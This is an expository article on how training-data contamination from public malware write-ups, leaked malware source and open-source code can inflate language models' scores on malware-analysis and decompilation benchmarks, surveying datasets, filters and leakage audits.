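# Training data contamination when language models are tested on malware and decompiled code

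## How a model can describe malware without analyzing it

Malware analysis means finding out what a malicious program does. Large language models now do part of this work. An analyst gives the model a suspicious file, or text extracted from it, and the model writes a description. Researchers test models by giving them malicious files with known behavior and grading the answers. Training data contamination can make these grades unreliable. Models learn from public text, and security companies publish detailed descriptions of the malware they find. A model that learned from such a description can answer correctly without analyzing the code. Tests on decompiled code, the C-like text that analysts reconstruct from a compiled program, have the same weakness when the original source code is public.

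*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research with language models, found data leakage in 57% of the papers it considered. Leakage here includes testing a model on public data that may have been in its training set. The figure doesn't measure how much leakage raises scores, which is harder to determine.

### What an analyst works from

An investigation starts from a sample, a single malicious file. Analysts identify it by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, which public databases use as an index. Samples that share code and a name make up a family, such as Mirai, which infects routers and cameras. The analyst has to work out what the sample does to the machine, how it starts again after a reboot, which servers it contacts, how it got in and how to remove it.

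Strings are the easiest evidence to use. They are readable text inside a file, such as web addresses, file paths, error messages and the names of system functions. Some are stored as plain text, and the program assembles or decrypts others only while it runs. A string can identify a malware family by itself if it occurs in that family's samples and no other's. *Rethinking and Exploring String-Based Malware Family Classification in the Era of LLMs* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls such strings family-specific.

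A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and malware authors usually strip out the names that the compiler would leave behind. A decompiler such as Ghidra reconstructs readable text from the instructions but has to invent labels. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) describes output in which a function appears as `FUN_00101169`, its parameter as `param_1` and a local variable as `iVar1`. In refinement, a language model rewrites this text with meaningful names, types and comments. The result is much easier to read. In Asjad's test, a second language model, acting as a blind judge, rated raw Ghidra output 1.46 out of 5 for usefulness and the refined version 4.89. But a reader can't tell from the refined text whether the model worked out a name from the flow of data or recalled it because the function looked familiar.

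### What a model brings to the file

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, a large set of numbers. The model keeps these parameters, not the documents themselves. Further training turns the model into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models as training data, and describes a crawler that gathers public web pages.

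The training cutoff is the date when a developer says the main training data ends, but it is less exact than it sounds. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a training data cutoff separately from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The page gives May 2026 as the reliable knowledge cutoff for a related model, Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic's training-data summary for that model (2026) gives a collection period that runs to July. A description of some malware from June 2026 could therefore be in the training data even though it came after the reliable knowledge cutoff.

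### Two routes to the same report

Suppose a security company published a write-up in 2024 about a malware family it named Graywick. (This example is invented.) According to the write-up, Graywick copies itself into the user's profile folder, creates a scheduled task so that it starts at every logon, and sends saved browser passwords to a remote server every ten minutes. The write-up also quotes an odd phrase, "copper lantern nine", that running copies use to recognize each other. A tester gives a Graywick sample to two models and asks what it does.

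One model finds "copper lantern nine" among the strings. It connects the phrase with the name Graywick, connects that name with the three published behaviors, and lists them. It would have given the same answer if the tester had left out the decompiled code.

The write-up was not in the other model's training data. This model traces a function that builds a path in the profile folder and copies the running file there. A second function takes that path and registers a task with a logon trigger. Elsewhere, a loop opens the browser's password store, sends the contents to an address and pauses for 600,000 milliseconds (ten minutes). The model derives the same three behaviors from this code.

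The two reports can match word for word, and a grader would give both full marks. The models would give different answers about a variant with the pause changed to thirty minutes, because the first model would still answer ten. They would also differ if asked for the family name, but there the first model would do better. Vendors assign that name, so the second model could not recover it by tracing the code unless the malware's authors happened to leave it in the file.

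Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that once a model recognizes a program, knowing the program's purpose lets it skip much of the work of understanding the code. They argue that even a coarse leak is harmful in these tests, whereas in many other security tests only an exact, detailed leak is a concern. For example, a person who knows only that a file is a password stealer reads every function with that in mind.

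Strings can give a model a shortcut even when it has no memory of the program. An early version of one of Spence and colleagues' private test programs still contained a hidden behavior's internal name as readable text, and an agent found the trigger by searching the strings. No model could have remembered the program, because it was new. Reading strings without context also leads to errors. In a trial for G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), GPT 5.1-mini classified a malicious Office document as clean but flagged a web domain as suspicious. That domain was the address that the analysis tool prints in its own header.

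It is unclear how often strings are enough to identify a malware family. Chen and colleagues matched strings from test samples against a database of family-specific strings and picked the right family out of 67 for 40% of samples. Uniform random guessing would be right about 1.5% of the time. Because the system used a purpose-built database rather than a model's memory, the 40% figure indicates how much identifying information strings carry, but it is little evidence of what any language model remembers.

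### What public material gives away

Write-ups reveal the most. A typical one is close to an answer sheet, since it names the family, lists its behaviors and server addresses, prints the hashes of samples and sometimes walks through commented pieces of decompiled code. Testers tend to choose the same samples because they need to know the right answers, which the write-ups already provide. Security research appears on company blogs, and G DATA's *LLMs in Security Research* (2026) notes that other outlets repost and share it. Deleting exact copies of a test item from the training data therefore leaves a good deal of related material behind. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussion threads among the things that such filtering can miss.

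Leaked source code reveals the original function and variable names, the comments, and the layout of the whole program, all of which compilation destroys. It doesn't necessarily explain plainly what the malware does, but a model that recognizes a decompiled function as part of a leaked program can supply the original names with little analysis. Because criminals reuse leaked code, one leak may let a model do this for many later samples.

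Decompilation datasets mostly contain ordinary software. Researchers compile functions from open repositories or public programming exercises, decompile the result and keep the original function as the reference answer. The original was already online. Asjad points to documented contamination in tests built on HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, and notes that evaluations of refinement rely heavily on textbook functions such as Fibonacci and binary search. In these datasets, the complete body of the function leaks, including its names.

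Training data can contain the answer to a test item without containing the item itself. A model may have learned what to write about a Graywick sample or a Fibonacci function without ever having seen the sample's bytes or Ghidra's decompiled version of the function. To connect the input with what it learned, the model needs some identifying feature, such as a string, an unusual constant or the structure of a familiar algorithm.

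### Presence, memory, prior knowledge and lookup

Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) observe in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* that the field has no agreed definition of contamination. The word often covers several different things that need separate evidence.

Training data can contain a test item without its answer. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this text contamination, and calls it ground-truth contamination when the data also includes the prompts and answers. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) makes a similar division and adds a case in which the model has seen a dataset's annotation guidelines. Jiang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with test material mixed in. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, adding the passages alone raised the score from 9.07 to 9.78, and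 adding them with questions and answers raised it to 11.45. On a sentiment test, the text alone gave the higher score, so answers in the data usually matter more than items alone, but not always. For malware, a string dump of the Graywick sample in a public archive would be the item, and the write-up would be its answer.

Training on an item does not guarantee that a model memorizes it, that is, becomes able to reproduce or use it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. If the estimate holds at that size (the paper's own models stopped at 1.5 billion parameters), the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of the text's size on disk. It may retain nothing usable from a blog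 post that appeared once, but it is more likely to have memorized material about a famous malware family with hundreds of pages about it. Heavy overlap between training data and a test also does not always affect scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, estimated 52% contamination for the question set Natural Questions, with virtually no effect on the score. For another test, HellaSwag, the report estimated both high contamination and a large gain in score.

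Prior knowledge is the general expectation that a model forms from many examples: a loop counter is probably called `i`, and ransomware probably deletes backups. It can look exactly like memorization. Asjad watched a model give the name `n` to the parameter of a recursive Fibonacci function, which could be competent reading, recall of one known solution or plain convention. Morris and colleagues make the same point with arithmetic, where a model can output a correct sum without ever having seen it. They therefore count as memorized only the information about an item x that a broader reference model lacks. If p(x) is the probability that the tested model gives to x, and r(x) the probability from the reference model, the memorized amount in bits is approximately

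log₂ max{p(x), r(x)} − log₂ r(x).

Suppose the reference model assigns a sentence from the Graywick write-up a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the tested model assigns it 2⁻²⁰. The tested model then has 40 bits of information specific to that sentence. If any broadly trained model would assign a sentence the same probability as the tested model does, the amount is zero.

Recall of a specific malware sample can be hard to distinguish from general knowledge of malware. An early account, Check Point Research's *GPT vs Malware Analysis* (2023), credited GPT-4 with a "huge latent cheat sheet" of answers from its training data. Its example was GPT-4's correct statement that a sample of the GandCrab ransomware deletes Windows' backup copies. But many ransomware families do that, and GPT-4 was working from highlights of a report on the file by VirusTotal, a public scanning service, so general knowledge of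 ransomware would have been enough to produce the statement. In the same trial, GPT-4 listed several of the sample's behaviors but did not name GandCrab from them, and its reply included a request for the user to run a search.

When a model with web access runs such a search during the test, it is doing lookup, which requires no memory of the sample. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate form of contamination.

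### A simple model of the score

Let m be the share of test items that a model answers from memory, q its accuracy on those items, and a its accuracy when it has to analyze the code. Its score S is then

S = m·q + (1 − m)·a.

With invented values of m = 0.4, q = 0.95 and a = 0.5, memory contributes 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and analysis contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so S = 0.68. A model with the same analytic skill but no memorized items would score 0.50, so memory adds 0.18, which equals m·(q − a). Song and colleagues define this gap more generally, as the score on a benchmark minus the score on items that are as free of contamination as possible.

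The score alone does not reveal m, because one equation cannot fix three unknowns. All of these combinations give 0.68:

| Share from memory (m) | Accuracy from memory (q) | Accuracy by analysis (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

On samples that nobody has described, the model in the top row would still score 68%, while the one in the bottom row would fall to 20%.

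Accuracy from memory can be well below 1. The G DATA analyst tested models on samples already covered in the analyst's own reports, because that made checking easy. The models may have trained on those reports if they were public, but the reports the models wrote still contained frequent mistakes in key points after five rounds of verification. Memory lowers the score when q is smaller than a, which could happen on a test full of altered variants like the thirty-minute Graywick.

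The formula also assumes that remembered items are no easier to analyze than the rest. If famous samples are simple, and the model would have analyzed 70% of them correctly without remembering them, memory adds only 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.70), or 10 percentage points.

Memory can also distort comparisons between conditions. Compiler optimization rearranges code and can make it harder to follow. If it cut analytic skill, a, from 0.5 to 0.3 while m and q stayed the same, the score would drop from 0.68 to 0.56, so a 20-point loss in skill would look like a 12-point loss. Asjad warns of this effect in refinement, where memory contributes most when the input is worst, because a model that has memorized the original function can produce clean code from badly mangled input without repairing anything.

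An estimate of m therefore has to come from something other than the score. The share of test items whose answers were in the training data would set a ceiling on m if a search caught every paraphrase and repost, but the Natural Questions result shows that m can be far below that ceiling.

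## Malware reports and leaked source in training data

Searching a model's training data is the most direct way to find out which test answers it could have memorized, but only a few developers publish theirs. Researchers can use these open datasets to see how leaked malware source and public write-ups get into training data, and which filters remove them. Most commercial models' training data isn't public, so researchers have to infer what it contains from what was online before the training cutoff and from whether similar material ended up in the open datasets.

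### The Zeus, Mirai, Babuk and Conti leaks

Malware authors normally keep their source code private, but it sometimes gets out through a theft, a quarrel or the author's own decision.

The Zeus malware stole online banking credentials, and its author sold it to other criminals as a kit. In May 2011, the complete source code of version 2.0.8.9 began to circulate on forums and file-sharing sites. Developers used it to build later banking malware, including Ice IX and Citadel.

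Someone using the name Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on Hack Forums on September 30, 2016. Days earlier, a network of Mirai-infected devices had knocked a security journalist's website offline with one of the largest floods of traffic then recorded. Copies soon appeared on GitHub, and other operators produced variants such as Satori.

The source of the Babuk ransomware appeared on a Russian-language forum in September 2021. It included a version for VMware's ESXi servers, which run many virtual machines. By May 2023, researchers at the security company SentinelOne had linked ten ransomware families to the leaked ESXi code.

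The Conti ransomware gang declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A leaker responded by publishing the gang's internal chats, starting on February 27, and the ransomware's source code followed in March. Within weeks a group called NB65 was using a modified version against Russian organizations.

The main malicious programs in all four leaks are written in C or C++, which matters for filtering. All four leaks also happened more than a year before September 2023, the date of the archive snapshot behind the best documented open code dataset, so timing alone doesn't exclude any of them.

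### Copies on GitHub and in forums

Tereszkowski-Kaminski, Dash and Suarez-Tangil, in *A Study of Malicious Source Code Reuse*, measured how malware code spreads between public sites. They cite an earlier survey by Rokon and colleagues, which found more than 7,000 malware repositories on GitHub and reported that the number doubled every three years. They collected 14,374 repositories, some from that survey and others linked to on underground forums. They added code from forum posts and attachments, and snippets from Stack Overflow. They then compared individual functions with a clone detector, which counted two functions as clones if they were identical, if they differed only in names and constants, or if some statements had also been added, changed or removed.

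In C and C++, 491,975 functions had a clone somewhere in the collection, and 448,653 of them came from the GitHub repositories. These clones linked 4,138 projects and forum threads, 3,706 of them in a single cluster. Smaller clusters are easier to interpret. One consists of seven ransomware projects that share functions for encrypting files and listing directories, and another of nine Linux malware projects that share code for starting a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. Java and Python had far fewer cloned functions (97,212 and 84,533), most of them from Stack Overflow.

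The collection also includes code that isn't malicious, such as video game cheats and tools with legitimate uses like network sniffers. To concentrate on malicious code, Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues built a filter and tested it on 100 malicious and 100 benign repositories. It kept 29 repositories, 27 of them malicious, for a reported precision of 93.1%, but it missed the other 73 malicious ones. The study didn't use dates, so its results don't establish who copied from whom. Its counts cover malware-related code in general and don't measure the spread of any one leak.

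Removing a leaked program's best-known repository from a training set leaves behind the functions that other projects copied from the program.

### How the StarCoder2 filters treat leaked source

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, by Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), provides the fullest public record of code filtering. Their project, BigCode, trained the StarCoder2 models on the dataset The Stack v2 and published an identifier for every source file. The code came from Software Heritage, a nonprofit that archives public repositories. BigCode took the most recent archived version of each GitHub repository's main branch, so the dataset could include repositories that have since disappeared from GitHub.

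BigCode chose which files to keep largely by license. GitHub's records listed no license for 96.93% of the repositories, so BigCode ran a license scanner over files with names such as LICENSE or README. It applied any license it found to every file under the same path. BigCode kept files with a permissive license or no license, and excluded files under commercial licenses or copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms.

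Under these rules, whether a leaked program stays in the dataset depends on the license file, if any, that its uploader included. The rules exclude a copy with a GPL file but keep one with no license file or with a permissive license, even if the uploader had no right to grant that license.

Copied code often loses its license information. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus traced the files in The Stack v2 through World of Code, a research collection that covers the version histories of nearly all public repositories. Of 582.9 million distinct files, 90.3 million appeared in more than one project. For 60.9 million of those, the earliest known project differed from the one that The Stack v2 recorded. These included 1,868,500 files labeled as having no license and 1,024,095 labeled permissive that came from projects with restrictive licenses, together about 0.5% of the dataset.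 The figures assume that a project's license covers all its files, which isn't always true, but they show that excluding one licensed copy doesn't reliably exclude the code.

BigCode then removed near-duplicates. The method breaks each file into overlapping runs of five tokens (5-grams), where a token is a word, symbol or similar small unit of text. If A and B are the sets of 5-grams in two files, their Jaccard similarity is

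J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. At 0.7 or above, the files count as near-duplicates. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the pipeline estimates the similarity from short fingerprints called MinHashes.

Suppose a file has 1,000 distinct 5-grams and someone changes k tokens that lie far apart. Each change replaces five 5-grams, so the similarity between the two versions is J = (1000 − 5k)/(1000 + 5k). With 35 changes, J is 0.702 and the altered copy still counts as a near-duplicate. With 36, J is 0.695 and the filter keeps both versions. Renaming one variable that occurs often enough could therefore get a variant of a leaked file past the filter. A leaked function pasted into a new file could also get through, because the filter compares whole files.

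Deduplication leaves one file from each group of duplicates. BigCode preferred the file from the repository with the most stars and forks, which would usually be the most popular copy of a leak. It then trained its largest model for about four and a half passes over the data, so the model saw each remaining file several times.

Other steps change what a model could learn from such a file. BigCode used a separate model to mask IP addresses, passwords and keys, which would hide many hard-coded server addresses. It also dropped files with very long stretches of encoded data, which would remove source files with an embedded payload. But it put the repository name and file path before the code about half the time, and it kept about 81 million Markdown files, the usual format for a project's description. If a repository is named after a malware family, the model can learn that name together with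 the code. BigCode removed answers to coding tests such as HumanEval, but its list of tests included none on malware analysis.

The malware scan used ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, with extra signatures from SaneSecurity. A signature is a pattern that identifies a known malicious file. The scan left out signatures with a high risk of false alarms. It covered source code, pull requests, notebooks and GitHub issues, and removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

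The ten file types with the most flagged files were plain text (13,281), HTML (11,336), JavaScript (10,210), VBScript (7,947), Logos (3,283), Markdown (2,736), linker scripts (1,390), XML (1,260), VBA (990) and JSON (547). C and C++ are not among them, so at most 547 of the dataset's roughly 20 million C files were flagged, or about 27 per million.

The scanner probably could not recognize C malware, although there may also have been little left after the earlier filtering. Antivirus signatures mainly describe files that reach victims. JavaScript and VBScript run directly from their text, so the source file and the malicious file are the same. C has to be compiled first, and a pattern taken from the compiled program usually won't match the source. Two of the ten most common signatures in the scan were for spam, which fits a tool that people use largely to check email. GitHub also holds thousands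 of malware repositories, and Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues found the most reuse in C and C++.

A low count from ClamAV is therefore poor evidence that a training set is free of leaked C source. After an earlier scan, BigCode removed flagged malicious files from version 1.2, but *The Stack*, the project's page on its datasets, describes that removal as "not exhaustive".

The account of the 2024 scan doesn't mention any of the four leaks, so it doesn't show whether Mirai, for example, is in The Stack v2. Jahanshahi and Mockus matched files by a hash of their contents. A researcher could compute the same hash for each file in a leaked archive and look for it among the published identifiers. A match would prove that the exact file was in the dataset, but a modified copy could be there without matching, because changing a single character changes the hash.

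### The Stack v3

The successor dataset draws on a direct crawl of GitHub that ended on August 7, 2025. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the full corpus contains more than 110 terabytes of code from 224 million repositories. It keeps all near-duplicates and gives each group of them a number, so researchers can count how many near-copies of a leaked file the crawl picked up, which isn't possible with a deduplicated set. As before, the dataset includes only files with a permissive license or no license.

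Model developers are more likely to train on a smaller subset of about 4.9 trillion tokens. For that subset, Hugging Face kept one file from each group of near-duplicates, choosing by most stars, then most forks, then a permissive license, then the oldest repository. The crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars, which removes many plain copies of popular repositories but not a leaked archive that someone has uploaded as a new repository, since GitHub doesn't record that as a fork.

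The crawler also discarded the contents of binary files, so a compiled malware sample can't enter the dataset. Its source code can, and so can a decompiled version saved as text.

Hugging Face lists no malware scan among the processing steps and warns that the dataset may contain malicious code. If nobody ran a scan, the change from 2024 would matter mostly for scripts and little for leaked C source, because the earlier scan removed little of that source.

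### Write-ups in general web crawls

Malware write-ups are ordinary web pages, so any broad crawl can bring them into a model's training data. Two teams have trained classifiers to find security content in FineWeb, an open dataset of cleaned pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *Primus* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extracted 20.3 million documents with 15.3 billion tokens. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) extracted about 125 million documents with 89.8 billion tokens.

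The sixfold difference shows how much such estimates depend on which texts a classifier labels as security. Yu and colleagues set a low threshold because, in checks by GPT-4o, fewer than half the texts scoring below it were relevant. Both teams found a large amount of security text in FineWeb, but neither counted malware write-ups separately, so their figures don't show how many malware samples or families the text describes.

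FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, so a page that stays online can appear many times. When Yu and colleagues removed near-duplicates across their whole selection, 20.3 million documents shrank to 3.4 million, or about one in six. Training a model directly on FineWeb could therefore repeat the same write-up several times, which makes memorization more likely. The ratio is an average across all kinds of security pages, and a little-known blog post may still have appeared only once.

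Some web datasets exclude the pages that would help most with decompiled code. C4, an older dataset, drops every page that contains a curly bracket. C uses curly brackets around the body of every function, so C4 would exclude a write-up that quotes decompiled C. Yu and colleagues applied most of C4's rules to their own curated collection, but not this one.

Hashes and server addresses raise a similar problem. *Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me* (2024), a study of how to train models on security text, calls them non-linguistic elements and notes that C4 tries to keep only natural language. The study selected 30 of its 60 source sites to teach a model technical detail, because those sites more often published technical material for experts. Two models trained on crawls of the same websites could therefore have learned different parts of a report, one only the prose and the other the hashes and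 code as well.

### Training sets that collect threat reports

Developers of security models deliberately train on write-ups. *CySecBERT* (2022) took more than 151,000 posts from 38 security blogs. *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025) lists security reports and technical blogs among its sources. More recent projects train larger models on far more text.

Primus-Seed, the curated part of the data that Yu and colleagues assembled at the security company Trend Micro, has the clearest inventory. It contains 190.9 million tokens. Its 7,301 malware entries average 187 tokens and its 11,317 report entries average 83, so they can link a malware family's name to a few behaviors but are too short to be full technical analyses. Full analyses are more likely to be among the 2,946 blog and news articles, which average 3,310 tokens, or the 76,919 pages from security companies' websites. The number of full analyses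 is unknown because the company pages also include product descriptions and other marketing text.

Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B on a larger collection. According to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), the company continued training a version of Llama 3.1 on about 5.1 billion tokens. The pipeline crawled the web, kept relevant pages, removed near-duplicates with MinHash and filtered for quality. fdtn-ai's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Q8_0-GGUF Model Card* lists threat-intelligence reports and exploit write-ups among the contents. Suryanto and colleagues note that the dataset remains closed, so nobody outside the company can look up a particular report.

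*VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish-language model with only 42 million parameters. One of its data-collection programs gathers and translates material from Malpedia, a catalog of malware families, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques and tools.

The table compares the sizes of these collections. The figure for CySecBERT covers only its blog posts, and the RedSage total includes some general educational text.

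| Training set | Sources likely to describe malware | Size |
|---|---|---|
| *CySecBERT* | 38 security blogs | over 151,000 posts |
| Primus-Seed (Yu and colleagues) | malware and report entries, blogs, company websites | 190.9 million tokens |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | threat-intelligence reports, exploit write-ups | about 5.1 billion tokens |
| RedSage (Suryanto and colleagues) | filtered web pages, security news, MITRE ATT&CK | about 11.8 billion tokens |
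| *VectraYX-Nano* | Malpedia, MITRE ATT&CK | about 170 million tokens |

Some of these projects rewrite their material, which makes it harder to find. Yu and colleagues had language models turn badly formatted web text into blog posts, textbook passages and questions with answers. Suryanto and colleagues generated about 266,000 conversations from their curated documents. A search for a sentence from the original report would miss a paraphrase or a Spanish translation, although a search for an unusual malware family name might still find it. A report can also reach a model whose developers never collected it themselves, because some developers reuse other collections. RedSage's training data, for example, includes 80,336 documents from Primus-Seed.

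Developers seek out malware code as well as write-ups. *XGen-Q* (2025) trained a model on malware source code and assembly, the readable form of machine instructions, to teach it malicious patterns. Anyone testing such a model on the same malware families would need separate evidence that it had not already seen the test samples.

RedSage shows how training data and tests can overlap by design. Suryanto and colleagues trained the model on curated documents and had language models write benchmark questions from the same documents. They removed generated conversations that were too similar to a benchmark question but kept the source documents in the training data. This overlap is reasonable for testing whether the model learned the material, but it makes comparisons with other models harder to interpret, since those models may never have seen the documents.

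### What can be inferred about closed models

Lozhkov and colleagues observed in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini disclosed no details of how they built their models. The developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeekCoder had released their models' parameters without disclosing the training data. A few projects, including OLMo, Pythia and BLOOM, published both. Today's leading laboratories still don't publish their training sets. Anthropic, for example, describes its sources but doesn't list pages that a researcher could search for a hash.

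For a closed model, the main evidence of contamination is how easy the material was to collect. A write-up of Mirai that has been on many websites since 2016 was probably in the training data of any model trained on a broad crawl, unless the developer removed it. Leaked source on GitHub is less certain to have been included, because license rules, deduplication or safety filtering could each remove a copy. A single post from the month before the training cutoff is even harder to judge. The open datasets can't provide a percentage for any of these cases, because a closed laboratory may use different crawls, stricter filters and purchased data that nobody else has.

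Finding a report in public training data doesn't show that the model memorized it. Yu and colleagues measured what a small general model gained from two passes over their curated and web data combined. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyber threats rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. On a task that involves identifying the attack techniques in a written description, the F1 score, which combines precision with completeness, rose from 0.272 to 0.314. Neither test measured whether the model could recall a particular sample. The gains could come from better general knowledge of security, even if the model forgot nearly all of the 7,301 malware entries.

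## Overlap between decompilation benchmarks and training code

Testers need source code to grade a decompiler, but it is rarely available for malware, so decompilation benchmarks use open-source programs. The reference answers are therefore source code that was public before the benchmark existed. This code is also more complete than a malware write-up, which may omit much of what a sample does.

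### How one function enters the training data

Suppose a programmer publishes a C function that checks whether a number is prime. A crawl of GitHub collects it, along with the copies other programmers made by forking the repository or pasting the function into their own projects. Researchers then compile the repository and publish the function with its machine code in an open dataset. The same algorithm also appears in textbooks and in solutions to programming exercises, whose writers may never have seen the repository.

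A pair of compiled code and its source leaks the most about a test, because it contains both the input and the answer. ExeBench, one of the most widely used datasets of such pairs, has 6.56 million C functions, of which only 7,134 are in its official test sets. *ExeBench-FHD* (Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran, 2026) notes that researchers both train and test decompilers on ExeBench. It also reports that 27.8% of all the functions have trivial bodies, such as a single return statement, which unrelated projects can easily share.

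Exercises are also common in these tests. The survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) lists the coding site LeetCode as the main source of exercise-based test programs. HumanEval-Decompile consists of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, translated into C. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) still tests on it, along with ExeBench and a C version of MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems written by crowd workers.

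### Audits of HumanEval and MBPP

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two open training datasets for the reference solutions to HumanEval and to the 500 test problems in MBPP. They first slid a window along the training code, one character at a time, and compared its contents with each solution by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They then ran the 500 closest matches for each solution through Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares program structure and ignores names and spacing. They counted a solution as seen if any match scored 100, the maximum, on either method.

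Researchers found 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's in the GitHub part of the Pile, an older training dataset. They found 18.9% and 20.8% in the Python part of The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, although The Stack's developers had already tried to remove both benchmarks by matching strings.

The largest StarCoderBase model, which was trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data and 33.8% of the other 396. Including the 104 raised its overall score by 7.8 points, to 41.6%. Those problems don't seem to have been easier than the rest. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of the whole test, and the Pile contained solutions to just two of the 104.

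Some matches were false. Dolos gave a full score to a pair of functions even though one counts the numbers that are at least zero and the other counts the numbers that are at most zero. Other matches were genuine but did not help the model. StarCoderBase failed to sum a simple series although similar solutions appeared at least ten times in its training data.

*MHPP* (2024) used a different detection tool and flagged 65.4% of the MBPP test set. It suggests this may be because MBPP's crowd workers were allowed to use internet references when they wrote the problems.

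### LessLeak-Bench

The broadest audit gives much lower figures. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with the Python, Java and C/C++ files in StarCoder's training data, which comes from The Stack. It used MinHash to find pairs with an estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7, this time over runs of two tokens. About 1.7 trillion comparisons yielded roughly 6,700 flagged pairs. Two people judged each pair, a third settled disagreements, and 1,950 pairs were confirmed as duplicates.

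The average leak rate was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. Most benchmarks had little or no leakage, but a few had a lot. QuixBugs, a set of 40 buggy programs, leaked completely because StarCoder's training data included a copy of its repository. Without QuixBugs, the Python average would be about 2%. BigCloneBench, a Java test of duplicate detection, had a rate of 55.7%, almost entirely because of one repository. The highest C/C++ rate was 8.3%, for a benchmark that draws on LeetCode.

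The three audits disagree widely about the same two benchmarks:

| Audit | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues, The Stack | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, StarCoder's data | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| *MHPP* | not given | 65.4% |

The unit of comparison probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows. Riddell and colleagues looked for a solution anywhere inside a file, while Zhou and colleagues compared it with the whole file. Suppose a file has 600 distinct two-token runs, 60 of which come from a pasted solution. The Jaccard similarity is 60/600, or 0.1, so the tool misses an exact copy. It can flag a pasted solution only if the solution makes up at least 70% of the file's distinct runs. The low rates in *LessLeak-Bench* are therefore better read as a minimum.

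Zhou and colleagues checked 83 benchmarks, none of which tests decompilation. The closest are C/C++ versions of HumanEval and MBPP, for which they found no duplicates in the training code. But they searched only C and C++ files for these, and a model that learned a solution in Python may still use it when it writes C.

They also compared scores on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems. StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. The ratio of 4.9 looks dramatic, but the difference is 3.5 points and the leaked group is small. (The paper gives APPS a leak rate of 10.8%, but its own count of 108 leaked problems in 10,000 comes to 1.1%.)

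*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), a decompilation benchmark, responds to the risk by relying mainly on comparisons between decompilers, which would be less affected if contamination inflated all scores equally. But contamination inflates some models' scores more than others. When Riddell and colleagues removed every MBPP problem with a match above 80, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9. The order of their models stayed the same, but *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) found that rankings changed between contaminated and uncontaminated tests. A conventional decompiler such as Ghidra gains nothing from leaked answers, so leakage biases any comparison between it and a language model in the model's favor.

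### How Decompile-Bench pairs binaries with source

*Decompile-Bench* is a much larger collection of compiled pairs. Tan, Tian and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,961 C and C++ repositories from The Stack v2, all with a permissive license and at least one star, at four optimization levels from O0 (none) to O3. This produced 450 gigabytes of binaries with about 100 million functions, although the projects' source contained only about 5 million.

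Matching each binary function to its source is difficult because optimization moves code and merges small functions into larger ones. The compiler's debugging records link machine instructions to source lines, but after optimization a single binary function can be linked to lines from several source functions. For each binary function, Tan and colleagues collected these lines, found every complete source function that contained any of them, and chose the one with the largest overlap.

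Filtering and deduplication reduced the 100 million pairs to two million. The filter removed about 45% because they came from system files or other projects' headers. Another 20% were duplicates within one binary, including 17 compiled versions of the same source code. A MinHash comparison across binaries removed a further 32%.

These filters only remove repetition within the dataset. Every training pair comes from a repository that was already in The Stack v2, so a model trained on The Stack v2 may have seen the source code it is asked to recover.

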